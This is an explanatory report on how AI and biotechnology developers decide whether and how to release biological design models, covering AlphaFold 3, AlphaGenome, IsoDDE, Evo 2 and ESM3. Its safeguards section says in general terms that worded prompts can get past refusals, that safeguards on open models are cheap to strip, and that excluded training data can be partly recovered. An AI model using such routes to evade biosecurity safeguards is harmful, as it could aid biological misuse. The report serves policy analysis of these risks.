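# How AI and Biotechnology Companies Decide Whether to Release Biological Design Capabilities

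## What companies are deciding when they release a biology model

Artificial intelligence (AI) is now an ordinary tool in biological research. Scientists use it to predict the shapes of proteins, design enzymes and plan experiments, and in 2025 a research team used it to write whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. The companies and university laboratories that build these systems must decide who may use them, in what form and on what conditions. In the United States, they do so largely without a regulator. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) found no federal legislation that sets up broad regulatory authority over AI in the biological sciences. Many existing restrictions are voluntary public commitments that no regulator enforces.

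### Two kinds of model

A biological design tool is a specialised AI model that is trained on biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, and predicts or generates molecules. Biologists write a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid in the chain. A model trained on many such strings learns their statistical patterns, much as a text model learns those of English. It can then score a sequence, estimate the effect of changing one letter, or propose a sequence not found in nature. One such model, ProGen, generated new versions of lysozyme, an enzyme in egg white and tears that breaks down bacteria. Some worked about as well as natural lysozymes while sharing as little as 31% of their sequence, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026).

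A general-purpose model is a large language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that works in ordinary language and can reason about many subjects, including biology. CRISPR-GPT, a system built around such a model, helps researchers plan gene-editing experiments. It proposes the short guide molecules that steer the editing enzyme to the right place and drafts the laboratory protocol. Junior researchers have used it to edit genes successfully.

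Language models and biological design tools are increasingly used together. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI agents, which are language models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools, can now operate biological design tools for a user. Someone who could not have installed a protein model may be able to use one by asking in plain English.

Companies usually run their leading general-purpose models on their own computers, but most biological design tools have open weights, so anyone can download, run and modify them. In a 2025 survey summarised by Chan and colleagues, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries and examined 57 of the most advanced. Of the tools they classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open source. They found no correlation between a tool's potential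 for misuse and how easily people could get it, which suggests that developers were not, on the whole, restricting riskier tools more than others.

### From a digital design to a biological agent

Knowledge and tools are dual-use when they can serve both beneficial research and deliberate harm. A model that estimates how readily a new virus spreads is useful to people developing a vaccine. Carter and Butchello point out in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, that it could also help someone design a more harmful variant. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious use of its models, said in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that the information behind weapons and antidotes overlaps. A developer can rarely remove the harmful use without affecting the beneficial one.

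A biological design has to be built before it can infect anyone. Bioengineers work in a cycle of designing, building, testing and learning, and the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) concludes that AI helps most at the design stage. To turn a design into an attack, a person would still have to obtain the materials, build the agent, test whether it works, make it into a weapon and release it, according to Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biotechnology. Building usually means ordering DNA from a manufacturer, and manufacturers that follow a voluntary screening standard check both the sequence and the customer. Many AI designs fail at the testing stage because they do nothing useful in a living cell.

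How much of this path AI can cover keeps changing. In March 2025 the National Academies committee judged that existing tools could redesign simple molecules such as toxins, with harm likely to stay local, but that none could design a virus from scratch. Later that year researchers used two genome models, Evo and Evo 2, to generate complete genomes for bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs were viable. The researchers had started from a well-known phage, and later analysis found that such designs stay close to known sequences, so the committee's finding should be qualified rather than discarded. Chan and colleagues wrote in 2026 that they knew of no published study in which anyone had designed a new human pathogen with AI and shown in the laboratory that it worked.

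### The range of release options

A developer can publish all, some or none of a model's code, training data and weights. The code defines the model's architecture. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and together with the code they make up the finished model. A competent team with the code, the data and enough computing power can train an equivalent model, so withholding the weights protects only as long as training remains expensive.

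Instead of handing over the model's files, a developer can keep the model on its own computers and let people send it requests through a web page or an application programming interface (API), which lets a user's own software send the requests.

| Release option | What the developer still controls | What outside scientists lose |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, code and data published | Nothing in practice: copies persist, and users can strip out built-in safeguards | Nothing, if they have the computers and skill to run the model |
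| Weights under licence | Who receives the first copy, and the legal terms on use and sharing | Free redistribution and, often, commercial use |
| Web server or API | The model itself: the developer can log requests, screen results, cap volume and withdraw the service | Inspection of the weights, most freedom to modify, and a fixed copy for repeating results |
| Trusted access | Who uses the capability and for what stated purpose, plus the controls of an API if the model stays hosted | Anonymity, and all access for those who cannot pass the vetting |
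| Internal use only | Everything, unless the model leaks | The tool, and the means of checking the developer's claims about it |

Licences vary in strength, and an ordinary open-source licence permits nearly everything. Carter and Butchello propose that riskier tools carry terms that forbid users from passing them on, and that users sign these terms instead of clicking "I agree". A licence gives the developer a legal claim after a breach but no technical means of preventing one. Releasing a model's weights is the irreversible step, and it matters more as open models improve. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy*, a 2026 paper on pre-release risk management, describes the gap between open-weight and leading closed models as considerably narrower than before.

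Openness also differs from ease of use. A published model is of little help to a biologist who has neither a programmer nor a suitable computer, but a well-built web server lets that biologist run it in an afternoon. Developers can therefore limit who downloads a model while letting more people use it. Google DeepMind does something like this with AlphaFold 3, its protein structure model. Anyone can use it through a hosted service, and academics can download the weights.

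Carter and Butchello base a nonbinding proposal on that difference. They sort tools into four risk levels and, at each level above the lowest, require less of users who want hosted access than of those who want a full copy. A broad model of protein or DNA sequences that no one has validated by experiment would be at level two. Everyone could use it through an API, but only identifiable users with a legitimate affiliation would receive the weights. Level four covers models trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and checked against new laboratory data. To get the weights of these models, users would have to show that they need them for a specific project.

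Vetting tends to favour people at rich, established institutions over those at new or poorly funded ones, particularly in the Global South. One of the experts whom Carter and Butchello interviewed warned that some scientists may not want to identify themselves because they fear their research interests will attract funding cuts or intimidation. Small laboratories may also lack the staff to examine applications year after year, and many journals and funders expect authors to share data and tools openly, which pushes academic developers towards the top row of the table.

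Pharmaceutical companies routinely keep models and data in-house because they regard them as property, so secrecy does not prove that a developer is being cautious. The terms of a release rarely show whether the developer was protecting the public, its revenue or both.

### Four safeguards that recur

Developers combine a release option with safeguards, and four safeguards are common. The first is data exclusion, which means leaving selected hazardous data, such as certain virus genomes, out of the training set. The developers of Evo 2 and ESM3, two open biology models, did this because a model's abilities depend on its data. AlphaFold, for example, learned from about 200,000 protein structures in a public databank and would have had little to learn from without such a collection. But virus data also give a model abilities that vaccine researchers need. A model may also partly recover what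 its developers left out, either by inferring it from related material or because someone trains it further on the missing data.

Trained refusal is a safeguard for language models. Developers show the model examples of dangerous requests that it should decline, then reward the answers that human reviewers or another AI system prefer. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a brief from an association of large AI developers, warns that this training changes a model's behaviour without removing the underlying ability. Carefully worded prompts can sometimes get past the refusals, and further training can undo them.

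Classifiers are separate programs that check each request and answer. When one flags a request, the service can block it or fall back to a less capable model. Companies can also monitor a user's whole history for suspicious patterns. But a filter strict enough to catch most misuse will also stop a good deal of legitimate science, and close monitoring intrudes on researchers' privacy.

The fourth safeguard is vetting users. A company may check a user's institutional email address, publication record, identity document or plan for a particular project. OpenAI uses such checks for GPT-Rosalind, a biology model for vetted organisations. These checks cause delays, can fail to detect a stolen identity, and do little to stop an insider with genuine credentials.

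Only some chatbot safeguards suit a biological design tool. A chatbot can refuse a request because the wording often reveals its purpose. A protein model receives only a string of amino-acid letters, and a vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker interested in the same protein would enter the same string. Chan and colleagues explain that such models do not represent intent, so they have no basis for treating the two users differently. A developer could add a filter to block certain sequences, but because it would judge only content, it would block the vaccine researcher too. The filter would also need a definition of a dangerous output, which is hard to write for a new sequence whose effects no one has tested.

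In July 2025 the Frontier Model Forum described refusal training and automated monitoring as common for language models but no more than theoretical for biological tools. Developers of biological tools therefore have to rely mostly on excluding data from training and controlling access. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer control access, so data exclusion is the main protection for an open biology model. Open general-purpose models have a similar weakness. Guerra's team at RAND tested several and found that removing their safeguards was cheap and close to trivial.

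### Who decides, and what a threshold does

In a large AI company, specialists usually advise on the release decision, executives make it, and the board oversees it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, a group of internal safety leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends safeguards. The company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result.

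Companies set capability thresholds so that they don't have to improvise that choice each time. A threshold is a level of dangerous ability, defined in a company's own policy, at which stronger safeguards are required. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets two, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and the company must have sufficient safeguards in place before releasing it. A model reaches "Critical" if it could open unprecedented new routes to severe harm, and safeguards are required while it is still in development. The National Academies committee recommended the same if-then approach to the US government, with data as the early warning. Under its recommendation, if someone assembles a dataset that links virus sequences to virulence, evaluators should check what models can do with it.

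How firmly a threshold of this kind holds depends on the company, because the company writes the definition, chooses or commissions the tests and judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. It can also reorganize the staff who do this work. According to an automatically generated summary of a news article, OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team in 2026 and moved its duties to other groups. Companies now face some outside pressure. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework to show how its practices fit new transparency requirements in California and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (OpenAI, 2026).

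Thresholds are harder to set in biology than in some other fields. In computer security, testers can see whether a model finds and exploits a weakness. *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* (2026), by SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risk, predicts no such clear line for biology, because harm there depends on what people manage to do in a laboratory. It expects a gradual rise in uplift, which is how much better a person performs a task with an AI system than with other available resources. At present, each company decides for itself how much uplift is dangerous.

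Many makers of biological design tools have no such procedures. Carter and Butchello found that well-resourced laboratories assess their tools case by case, each using its own methods, and that many other developers lack both the biosecurity expertise and the money for a full assessment. These groups often post their model weights out of habit, because their colleagues do.

### How uncertain the danger is

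Nobody has measured how much AI raises the chance of a biological attack. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, told The Irish Times that scientists have reached no consensus on the level of risk, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the uncertainty as substantial. Language models do very well on written or computer-based tests, but their help has been much harder to detect in laboratory work.

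The leading model in the original Virology Capabilities Test study scored 43.8% on specialised troubleshooting questions, while virologists scored 22.1% on questions within their own areas of expertise. A 2026 study of computer-based biology tasks found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Earlier studies of attack planning, by RAND and by OpenAI (with 100 participants), found no statistically significant advantage from AI.

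The best evidence on practical skill comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published in February 2026. They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Of these, 76 randomly chosen participants could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Participants worked alone on five tasks that modelled the steps a laboratory takes to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a stand-in virus that researchers commonly use to deliver gene therapy.

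Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). We can infer almost nothing about which group had the advantage from a difference of one person. The partial results favored the AI group. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a reduced chance of success) to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single AI model.

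This is evidence against the fear that mid-2025 chatbots could turn a beginner into a competent virologist, but it does not settle much else. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group to finish the core tasks. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and kept the steps separate, so the results are limited evidence about a whole project from start to finish. The participants were novices. A trained biologist might get more from the same model by spotting its wrong answers. The trial did not test specialised biological design tools, and its language models are now more than a year old. Some researchers argue that such studies understate the danger because hands-on skill is less of a barrier than biologists suppose.

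Testers can let a model attack a simulated computer network from beginning to end, but they cannot ethically ask volunteers to build a biological weapon to see whether AI helps. Guerra told The Irish Times that even a study with an influenza virus would often be unsafe. Researchers instead use harmless substitutes, single steps and written tests, each of which leaves out part of the process. Laboratory studies are also slow and expensive, so a company may release several new models before the results on an old one appear. In 2025 several major developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests had failed to rule out that the models could help a novice develop a weapon, although they had not shown that the models were dangerous.

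## AlphaFold 3 and AlphaGenome: commercial and security reasons for restricting a model

In May 2024 Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and the molecules attached to them, but kept the model's code and weights private. The company's own safety assessment had found the model safe to release. In its statements, the company attributed most of the restrictions to a sister company's drug business, though from outside they looked like biosecurity measures.

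### The web server and what it left out

Google DeepMind was unusually open with AlphaFold 2, the predecessor of AlphaFold 3. It published the code in 2021 and later put predicted structures for 200 million proteins in a free database. Other scientists adapted the code to design proteins and to study how proteins fit together. AlphaFold 3 can also predict how a protein fits with DNA, RNA and ligands, which are molecules that attach to a protein and include many drugs. *Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs reveal AI able to predict large swathes* (Kahn, 2024) reports that in the developers' tests, AlphaFold 3 correctly predicted 76% of interactions between proteins and small molecules, compared with 52% for the best earlier software.

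Drug companies will pay for that ability. Isomorphic Labs was already using AlphaFold 3 to look for new medicines and had partnerships with Eli Lilly and Novartis. The London company spun out of Google DeepMind, and Demis Hassabis is chief executive of both.

Nature published the AlphaFold 3 paper on 8 May 2024 with pseudocode, which a programmer would still have to turn into working software. Outside scientists could use the model only through a free website, the AlphaFold Server. They could use it only for non-commercial work and could run ten predictions a day, which Google DeepMind later raised to 20. They had to choose ligands from a fixed list, so they could not try out a new drug candidate. The server also blocked a small number of viral protein sequences.

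### The protest and the November release

Roland Dunbrack of Fox Chase Cancer Center reviewed the AlphaFold 3 paper for Nature and repeatedly asked for the code but did not get it, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst* reported that he told the editors publishing without code would be a mistake, and that they did not show him the revised paper before it appeared.

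Dunbrack and nine colleagues sent the journal an open letter, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility* (Wankowicz, Beltrao et al., 2024). They accepted that companies may profit from their inventions but objected to a peer-reviewed paper whose claims readers could not test. The paper claimed centrally that the model could predict how new drug-like molecules bind, but the server did not accept such molecules. The daily quota also ruled out large studies, and they expected that turning the pseudocode into comparable software would take months. More than 1,050 scientists endorsed the letter.

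After the first 500 or so people had signed the letter, AlphaFold 3's developers announced on X that they would release the model and its weights for academic use within six months. Bryce Johnson, a doctoral student who had signed, pointed out in Undark's *Why AlphaFold 3 Needs to Be Open Source* that a social media post was not a binding agreement. Google DeepMind kept the promise, announcing the release of the code and weights on 11 November in an update to *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life's molecules* (2024).

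Anyone could download the AlphaFold 3 code for non-commercial use, but researchers had to ask Google for the weights. On its request form, Google DeepMind asks for an institutional email address and a website that confirms the institution exists. Applicants must belong to a non-commercial organisation, such as a university or government body. Google decides at its sole discretion and aims to reply within two or three business days, which leaves little time to examine an applicant's research closely. Recipients may not share the weights outside their organisation, and each copy contains a unique identifier that could help Google trace a leak.

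The key rules that Google lists on the form concern commercial use, the training of similar models, sharing, and the labelling of results. None of them mentions pathogens. According to its *AlphaFold 3* guidance, Monash University in Australia supplies the code and reference data on its own computers, but each user has to obtain the weights from Google. The university recommends legal advice for any project with commercial interests.

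### Which reason explains which restriction

Pushmeet Kohli, who leads Google DeepMind's science research, told Nature that the company had to balance scientific access against "not compromising Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery" (quoted in The Decoder, 2024). That explains the fixed list of ligands and the ban on commercial use, because a drug company that could enter its own candidate molecules would need Isomorphic less. It also explains why the company withheld the weights, since anyone who had them could run the model on ligands outside the list.

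The company's security analysis gave little support for any of these limits and no security reason for limiting the ligands. Griffin, Howard and colleagues wrote in *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3*, published on launch day, that the model did not materially increase risk over structure prediction tools already available. They had consulted more than 50 experts since the early days of AlphaFold, in fields from virology to national security, and an internal safety council had reviewed their assessment. They stressed that AlphaFold predicts structures and cannot design new proteins. They also compared it with the public Protein Data Bank, which already holds structures from viruses and other pathogens.

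Only the block on viral sequences had a stated security purpose, and Griffin and colleagues described it as a trial. They wanted to learn how screening might work for later, more powerful models, and they kept the block narrow to avoid obstructing useful research.

| Restriction in May 2024 | Reason that best fits | Position after November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| No new drug-like molecules | Commercial: drug binding is Isomorphic's business | Gone for academics who run their own copy |
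| No commercial use | Commercial | Still in force for the server and the weights |
| Ten predictions a day | Unclear: a quota saves computing costs and also prevents large drug searches | No effect on a copy run elsewhere |
| No code or weights | Commercial, on Kohli's account | Code public, weights on request for non-commercial users |
| A few viral sequences blocked | Security, as a trial | No effect on a copy run elsewhere |

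The November release supports this reading. Academics with the weights could now enter any ligand, the crucial change according to the Nature report excerpted in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*. They could also enter any viral protein, because the filter on Google's server did not apply to copies run on university computers. For these users, Google DeepMind gave up the only restriction with a stated security purpose but kept the ban that protected revenue. Some security value remained, since Google knew who had requested the weights. But a company that thought the weights were dangerous would be unlikely to have promised them in response to a protest about reproducibility.

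The biosecurity assessment may well have been right, but outsiders cannot check it because Griffin and colleagues published no test results, only whom they consulted and how the review worked. The developers claimed that the model was much better than existing tools for science but gave attackers no material advantage. Both claims can be true, because poor structure prediction may not be the main obstacle for an attacker. The comparison with available tools also becomes easier to pass over time, because once AlphaFold 3 and its imitators are public, developers measure the next model against them.

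Nature's response made it harder for readers to tell whether biosecurity was a real concern or a convenient excuse. Its editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, told Retraction Watch that the journal considers many factors when code is unavailable, including "the potential implications for biosecurity". She was describing a general policy and did not say that biosecurity had decided this case. Johnson took her to be suggesting that it had, and replied that Google DeepMind had never explicitly given that reason. A later Nature editorial argued instead that most research is now privately funded and that journals should work with companies so that more of it goes through peer review.

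### AlphaMissense and AlphaGenome

Google DeepMind had earlier restricted AlphaMissense, a model it published in September 2023 that estimates whether changing one amino acid in a human protein is likely to cause disease. The company released the source code but withheld parts of the model to "prevent use in potentially unsafe applications", according to the paper, as quoted in Undark. Johnson, citing MIT Technology Review, writes that the company's responsible AI team and an unnamed outside biosafety expert assessed that decision.

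Google DeepMind was therefore willing to give a safety reason in public when it had one, so the lack of one for AlphaFold 3 suggests that it had none. Johnson argued that if AlphaFold 3 did raise biosecurity concerns, Nature should have demanded a release like that of AlphaMissense. Scientists could then have rebuilt the model and checked it, but the time and money needed to rebuild it would have slowed down a malicious user. That protection works only against people with less skill or patience than the researchers in a university laboratory. Outsiders also cannot judge the original decision on AlphaMissense, because they don't know the expert's name or reasoning.

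AlphaGenome predicts how changes in DNA affect the way cells use their genes, and can read up to a million DNA letters at once. From June 2025, researchers could use it only through an API and only for non-commercial work. Google DeepMind released the weights on 28 January 2026, by which time more than 3,000 scientists were using the model and sending about a million requests a day, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind open-sources AlphaGenome medical research model* (2026). The model runs on a single high-end graphics processor, so a modest laboratory can use it without Google's help.

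AlphaGenome is only partly open source. Its code has an open-source licence, but its weights come under Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Model Parameters Terms of Use* (2025). Except for journalism, these terms bar companies from using the weights and bar anyone else from using them on a company's behalf. Users may not rely on the model for clinical purposes, and they may train other models with it only where the terms expressly allow that. A general clause prohibits "dangerous, illegal or malicious activities", such as giving instructions for making illegal substances or trying to get round safety filters, but no clause mentions pathogens, toxins or biological weapons.

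Users may pass AlphaGenome's weights on to other non-commercial organisations if they include the terms, whereas users of AlphaFold 3 may share its weights only within their own organisation. Commercial interests could explain the tighter restriction on AlphaFold 3, because predicting how drugs bind is central to Isomorphic's business and AlphaGenome's predictions are less relevant to it. Security explains the difference less well, because Google DeepMind had declared AlphaFold 3 safe.

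Google can end a user's right to the weights and demand that they delete every copy but, as with any licence, it has no technical means of forcing them to comply. Because users can redistribute the file, Google may not even know who has it. Universities will mostly obey such terms because they have reputations and legal departments, but someone planning a biological attack has much less reason to do so.

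### Open reproductions of AlphaFold 3

Other scientists began rebuilding AlphaFold 3 within weeks of the paper. By 6 June 2024, researchers were aiming to create fully accessible versions (Callaway, 2024, *Who will make AlphaFold3 open source?*). Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University, told GEN that his group had started work from the published pseudocode. He wanted to study where the model fails, which requires the weights, and to let others train new variants, possibly on private data. His group had already helped to build OpenFold, a trainable copy of AlphaFold 2.

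The new version, OpenFold3, has an Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use. Although its developers present the project as open, they first limited a test version to approved collaborators. In 2025, scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) released Boltz-2, an open-source model of the same family that can also predict how strongly a potential drug binds to a protein. By February 2026, models built on AlphaFold 3's design had nearly matched its performance, according to Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*.

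The ban on commercial use therefore became much less effective in less than two years. A drug company that could not use AlphaFold 3 could use an open model of similar design. Google DeepMind has also relaxed its own terms by replacing the original non-commercial licence on its *AlphaFold 3* code repository with the Apache 2.0 licence, although researchers must still apply for the weights.

The reproductions also show that withholding weights gives little protection once the method is published. Dunbrack and his colleagues were right that reproducing the model from pseudocode would take other scientists a great deal of work, but several groups did it. Google's filter on viral sequences does not apply to their models, and each group decides for itself whether to add one. If AlphaFold 3 had been dangerous, Google DeepMind would have needed to withhold the method as well as the weights, and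 peer review exists partly to prevent such secrecy.

### Isomorphic's unpublished drug-design engine

Isomorphic has since withheld the method of a more powerful system, its Drug Design Engine (IsoDDE). The 27-page technical report released with the announcement on 10 February 2026 contains many results but little about how the system works. Isomorphic Labs (2026) claims that IsoDDE is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest part of a benchmark, where the proteins and ligands differ most from those in the training data. It also claims that IsoDDE predicts binding strength better than slower physics-based methods. The system can reportedly use a protein's amino-acid sequence alone to find places where a drug might attach.

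AlQuraishi told Scientific American that the engine was a major advance, on the scale of an AlphaFold 4, but complained that "we know nothing of the details". Isomorphic does not plan to reveal them. It has deals with Johnson & Johnson, Eli Lilly and Novartis that could be worth billions of pounds, and it gave no security reason for the secrecy when it announced the engine. When Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced new investment that May, its president, Max Jaderberg, credited the engine with finding viable drug candidates at unprecedented speed.

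Trade secrecy still gives some security. Only Isomorphic and whoever it chooses to work with can use IsoDDE, so an attacker would have to steal the system or recruit an insider.

That benefit is a by-product of a business decision, and it could disappear if Isomorphic found it more profitable to license the engine widely. Even if access stays restricted, the benefit may not last. Gabriele Corso, who co-developed Boltz-2, called IsoDDE's results a new baseline for his team to match and then pass. He doubts that private data were essential to those results and expects large improvements from data already available. If he is right, an open model with similar abilities could appear without any leak from Isomorphic. By publishing its results, the company has shown competitors what is achievable, and Jaderberg said he hoped the report would "galvanize" them.

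The security benefit is even harder to check. Biosecurity specialists cannot test IsoDDE for dangerous abilities unless Isomorphic invites them, and the company's announcement describes tests of accuracy but none of misuse. Outsiders also do not know what data went into it. Diego del Alamo, a structural biologist at Takeda Pharmaceuticals, noted that Isomorphic had made extensive efforts to work with drug companies that hold private structural data. Jaderberg said the engine has several versions, including some for partners, that draw on different data sources, so testing one version might reveal little about another. Secrecy keeps the engine from attackers, but also from academic vaccine researchers and anyone who might discover that it is dangerous.

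### What the bioresilience programme commits Google DeepMind to

On 16 July 2026, Google DeepMind and Isomorphic announced a joint programme to prevent misuse of their models and help governments and scientists prepare for outbreaks. Google DeepMind's *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026) reports more than 15 partnerships over the previous year. The company is giving trusted researchers access to its latest AI systems for designing vaccines and other countermeasures. Isomorphic has set up a unit that will use IsoDDE during new outbreaks to design treatments and diagnostic tests with governments and non-profit organisations. Public health bodies would benefit from IsoDDE but could not inspect it, and Isomorphic would still choose whom to help.

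Other parts of the programme are at an earlier stage. Google DeepMind is adapting SynthID, its technology for watermarking AI-generated content, to biological sequences. A DNA manufacturer could then recognise that a customer's order came from an AI model and examine it more closely. But a watermark identifies only the output of models whose developers use it, and someone with an open model could leave the watermark out. The company is also exploring whether AlphaGenome could help identify pathogens from DNA samples. The announcement sets no deadline for either project.

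Google DeepMind says that for its general-purpose Gemini models, staff work out how someone might misuse a model, test for that, add safeguards and monitor use. Helen King, the company's vice president of responsibility, made the firmest promise in an interview for Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons*. She said that Google DeepMind would not launch a model that had reached a "critical capability level", the company's term for a capability threshold, without appropriate safeguards. She also said that no model has reached that level, a judgement based on the company's own evaluations.

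Axios also reported that the company's safety framework treats access for trusted partners as a "low-risk" restricted release rather than a public deployment. That is reasonable if the company vets its partners well, but it makes vetting one of the main safeguards. Google DeepMind does not explain in its announcement how it decides whom to trust.

The programme also covers a risk that received little attention in the AlphaFold 3 assessment. In 2024, Griffin and colleagues could assume that people needed scientific expertise to use a specialised biology model effectively. Google DeepMind now acknowledges a risk in pairing general-purpose models such as Gemini with specialised ones, according to AI News' *Examining Google DeepMind AI bioresilience push* (2026). AI agents can now run specialised models for a user, so testing a biology model on its own may understate what an untrained person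 can do with it.

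## Evo 2 and ESM3: open models trained without certain virus data

In February 2025 the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in Palo Alto, published Evo 2, a model of DNA that anyone can download in full. The developers' main safeguard was to leave certain viruses out of the training data. EvolutionaryScale, a start-up that sold access to protein models, had also left virus data out of ESM3, launched in 2024, but it made a different choice about openness.

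### What the Evo 2 developers left out

Evo 2 is a genome language model, which learns from long strings of nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA. The Arc Institute built it with the chip maker NVIDIA and researchers from Stanford and two University of California campuses. They trained it on 9.3 trillion nucleotides from more than 128,000 genomes, including those of bacteria, plants, humans and phages, according to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025). Training took several months on more than 2,000 NVIDIA processors.

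Evo 2 can process up to a million nucleotides at once, which lets it relate distant parts of a genome. In one test on variants of the breast cancer gene BRCA1, it was more than 90% accurate at telling harmless mutations from those that might cause disease.

The Arc Institute excluded pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms from Evo 2's training data, citing "potential ethics and safety risks". NVIDIA describes the excluded material more exactly as viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The first Evo model also excluded these viruses, but it was trained only on bacteria and phages, so it lacked data on many other forms of life too. Evo 2's training data covers all the main branches of life, so its developers had to remove the viruses deliberately. Tina Hernandez-Boussard, a professor of medicine at Stanford, and members of her laboratory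 advised them on responsible development.

The developers then checked whether the exclusion had worked. In one kind of test, a model predicts how well different variants of a virus will function, and researchers compare its predictions with laboratory measurements. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Evo 2 did poorly on such tests for viruses that infect humans, which was the result the developers wanted. They disclosed this to users in the preprint that accompanied the release of the model's weights.

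Nature published the peer-reviewed paper *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* in March 2026. The developers call Evo 2 "fully open" and have released its weights, code and whole training dataset, so outsiders can search the dataset to see what is missing. Google DeepMind offered nothing comparable for AlphaFold 3, whose safety assessment did not include test results.

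The developers tested Evo 2 as published, but a user with the weights can change the model. Researchers outside the Arc Institute, two of whom had co-authored the Evo 2 preprint, later found that people can partly undo data exclusion once a model's weights are public, according to Bloomfield and colleagues. The Arc Institute cannot correct or withdraw copies people already have, a problem with open release that Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* raises.

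### ESM3 and the sale of access

ESM3 works with proteins instead of DNA. EvolutionaryScale demonstrated it by designing a new green fluorescent protein, a glowing molecule that biologists use to label cells. The new protein shared only 58% of its sequence with its closest natural relative. The company estimated that evolution would have taken more than 500 million years to produce that much change, according to Maginative's *EvolutionaryScale Emerges from Stealth with ESM3, the Largest Protein Language Model*.

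EvolutionaryScale left viral proteins out of ESM3's training data, which made the model score noticeably worse on virus-related benchmarks. The company published a small version for researchers and offered the larger versions only through an API. It also outlined plans to assess risks and work with governments and policy experts.

Commercial and security reasons both favoured that division. The larger models were the most worth paying for, and they were also likely to be more capable if misused. Through an API, the company could charge for them and monitor their use, neither of which it could do with the small open model.

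EvolutionaryScale needed revenue. At launch, it announced more than $142 million in seed funding from investors including Amazon and NVIDIA's venture capital arm. It planned to offer ESM3 through Amazon's cloud service, where customers could adapt the model to their private data, and through NVIDIA's software for businesses.

EvolutionaryScale pursued this plan for less than a year and a half. Its team joined Biohub, a non-profit medical research organisation founded by Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg, in November 2025, according to *Gunderson Client EvolutionaryScale Team Joins Biohub in Strategic Transaction* (2025), a notice from the company's law firm, Gunderson Dettmer. Alex Rives, EvolutionaryScale's co-founder and chief scientist, became Biohub's head of science.

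The release policy also changed in May 2026, when Biohub (2026) made a new generation of the team's models free to scientists everywhere. Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution* (2026) describes the models as open source. One of them, ESMC, was trained on about 2.8 billion protein sequences, and another, ESMFold2, predicts protein structures and helps design binders, which are proteins that attach to a chosen target. Biohub reported that ESMFold2 was better than AlphaFold 3 at predicting how antibodies attach to their targets. In laboratory tests of small binders against five targets in cancer and immunology, 36% to 88% of the designs worked, depending on the target.

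The team had kept its best models behind an API. Soon after it no longer had to earn money from them, it began giving better ones away, which meant giving up the control the API had provided. This suggests that revenue had been a large part of the reason for the API, although the team may also have concluded that the risk was low.

It is also unclear whether the team still excludes virus data. The Arc Institute described its exclusion when it announced Evo 2, but Biohub said in its announcement only that the sequences came "from across all of life". Biohub may have kept the safeguard without mentioning it, but no rule required it to do so or to disclose dropping it.

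### Sixteen working phages

The best-known use of the Evo models so far is the design of whole phages, viruses that infect bacteria. Samuel King, Brian Hie (also a senior author of the Evo 2 paper) and colleagues at Stanford and the Arc Institute designed them, hoping that such phages could one day treat antibiotic-resistant infections. They posted a preprint in September 2025, according to Science News' *AI generated its first working genome*, and Science published the reviewed paper on 6 August 2026.

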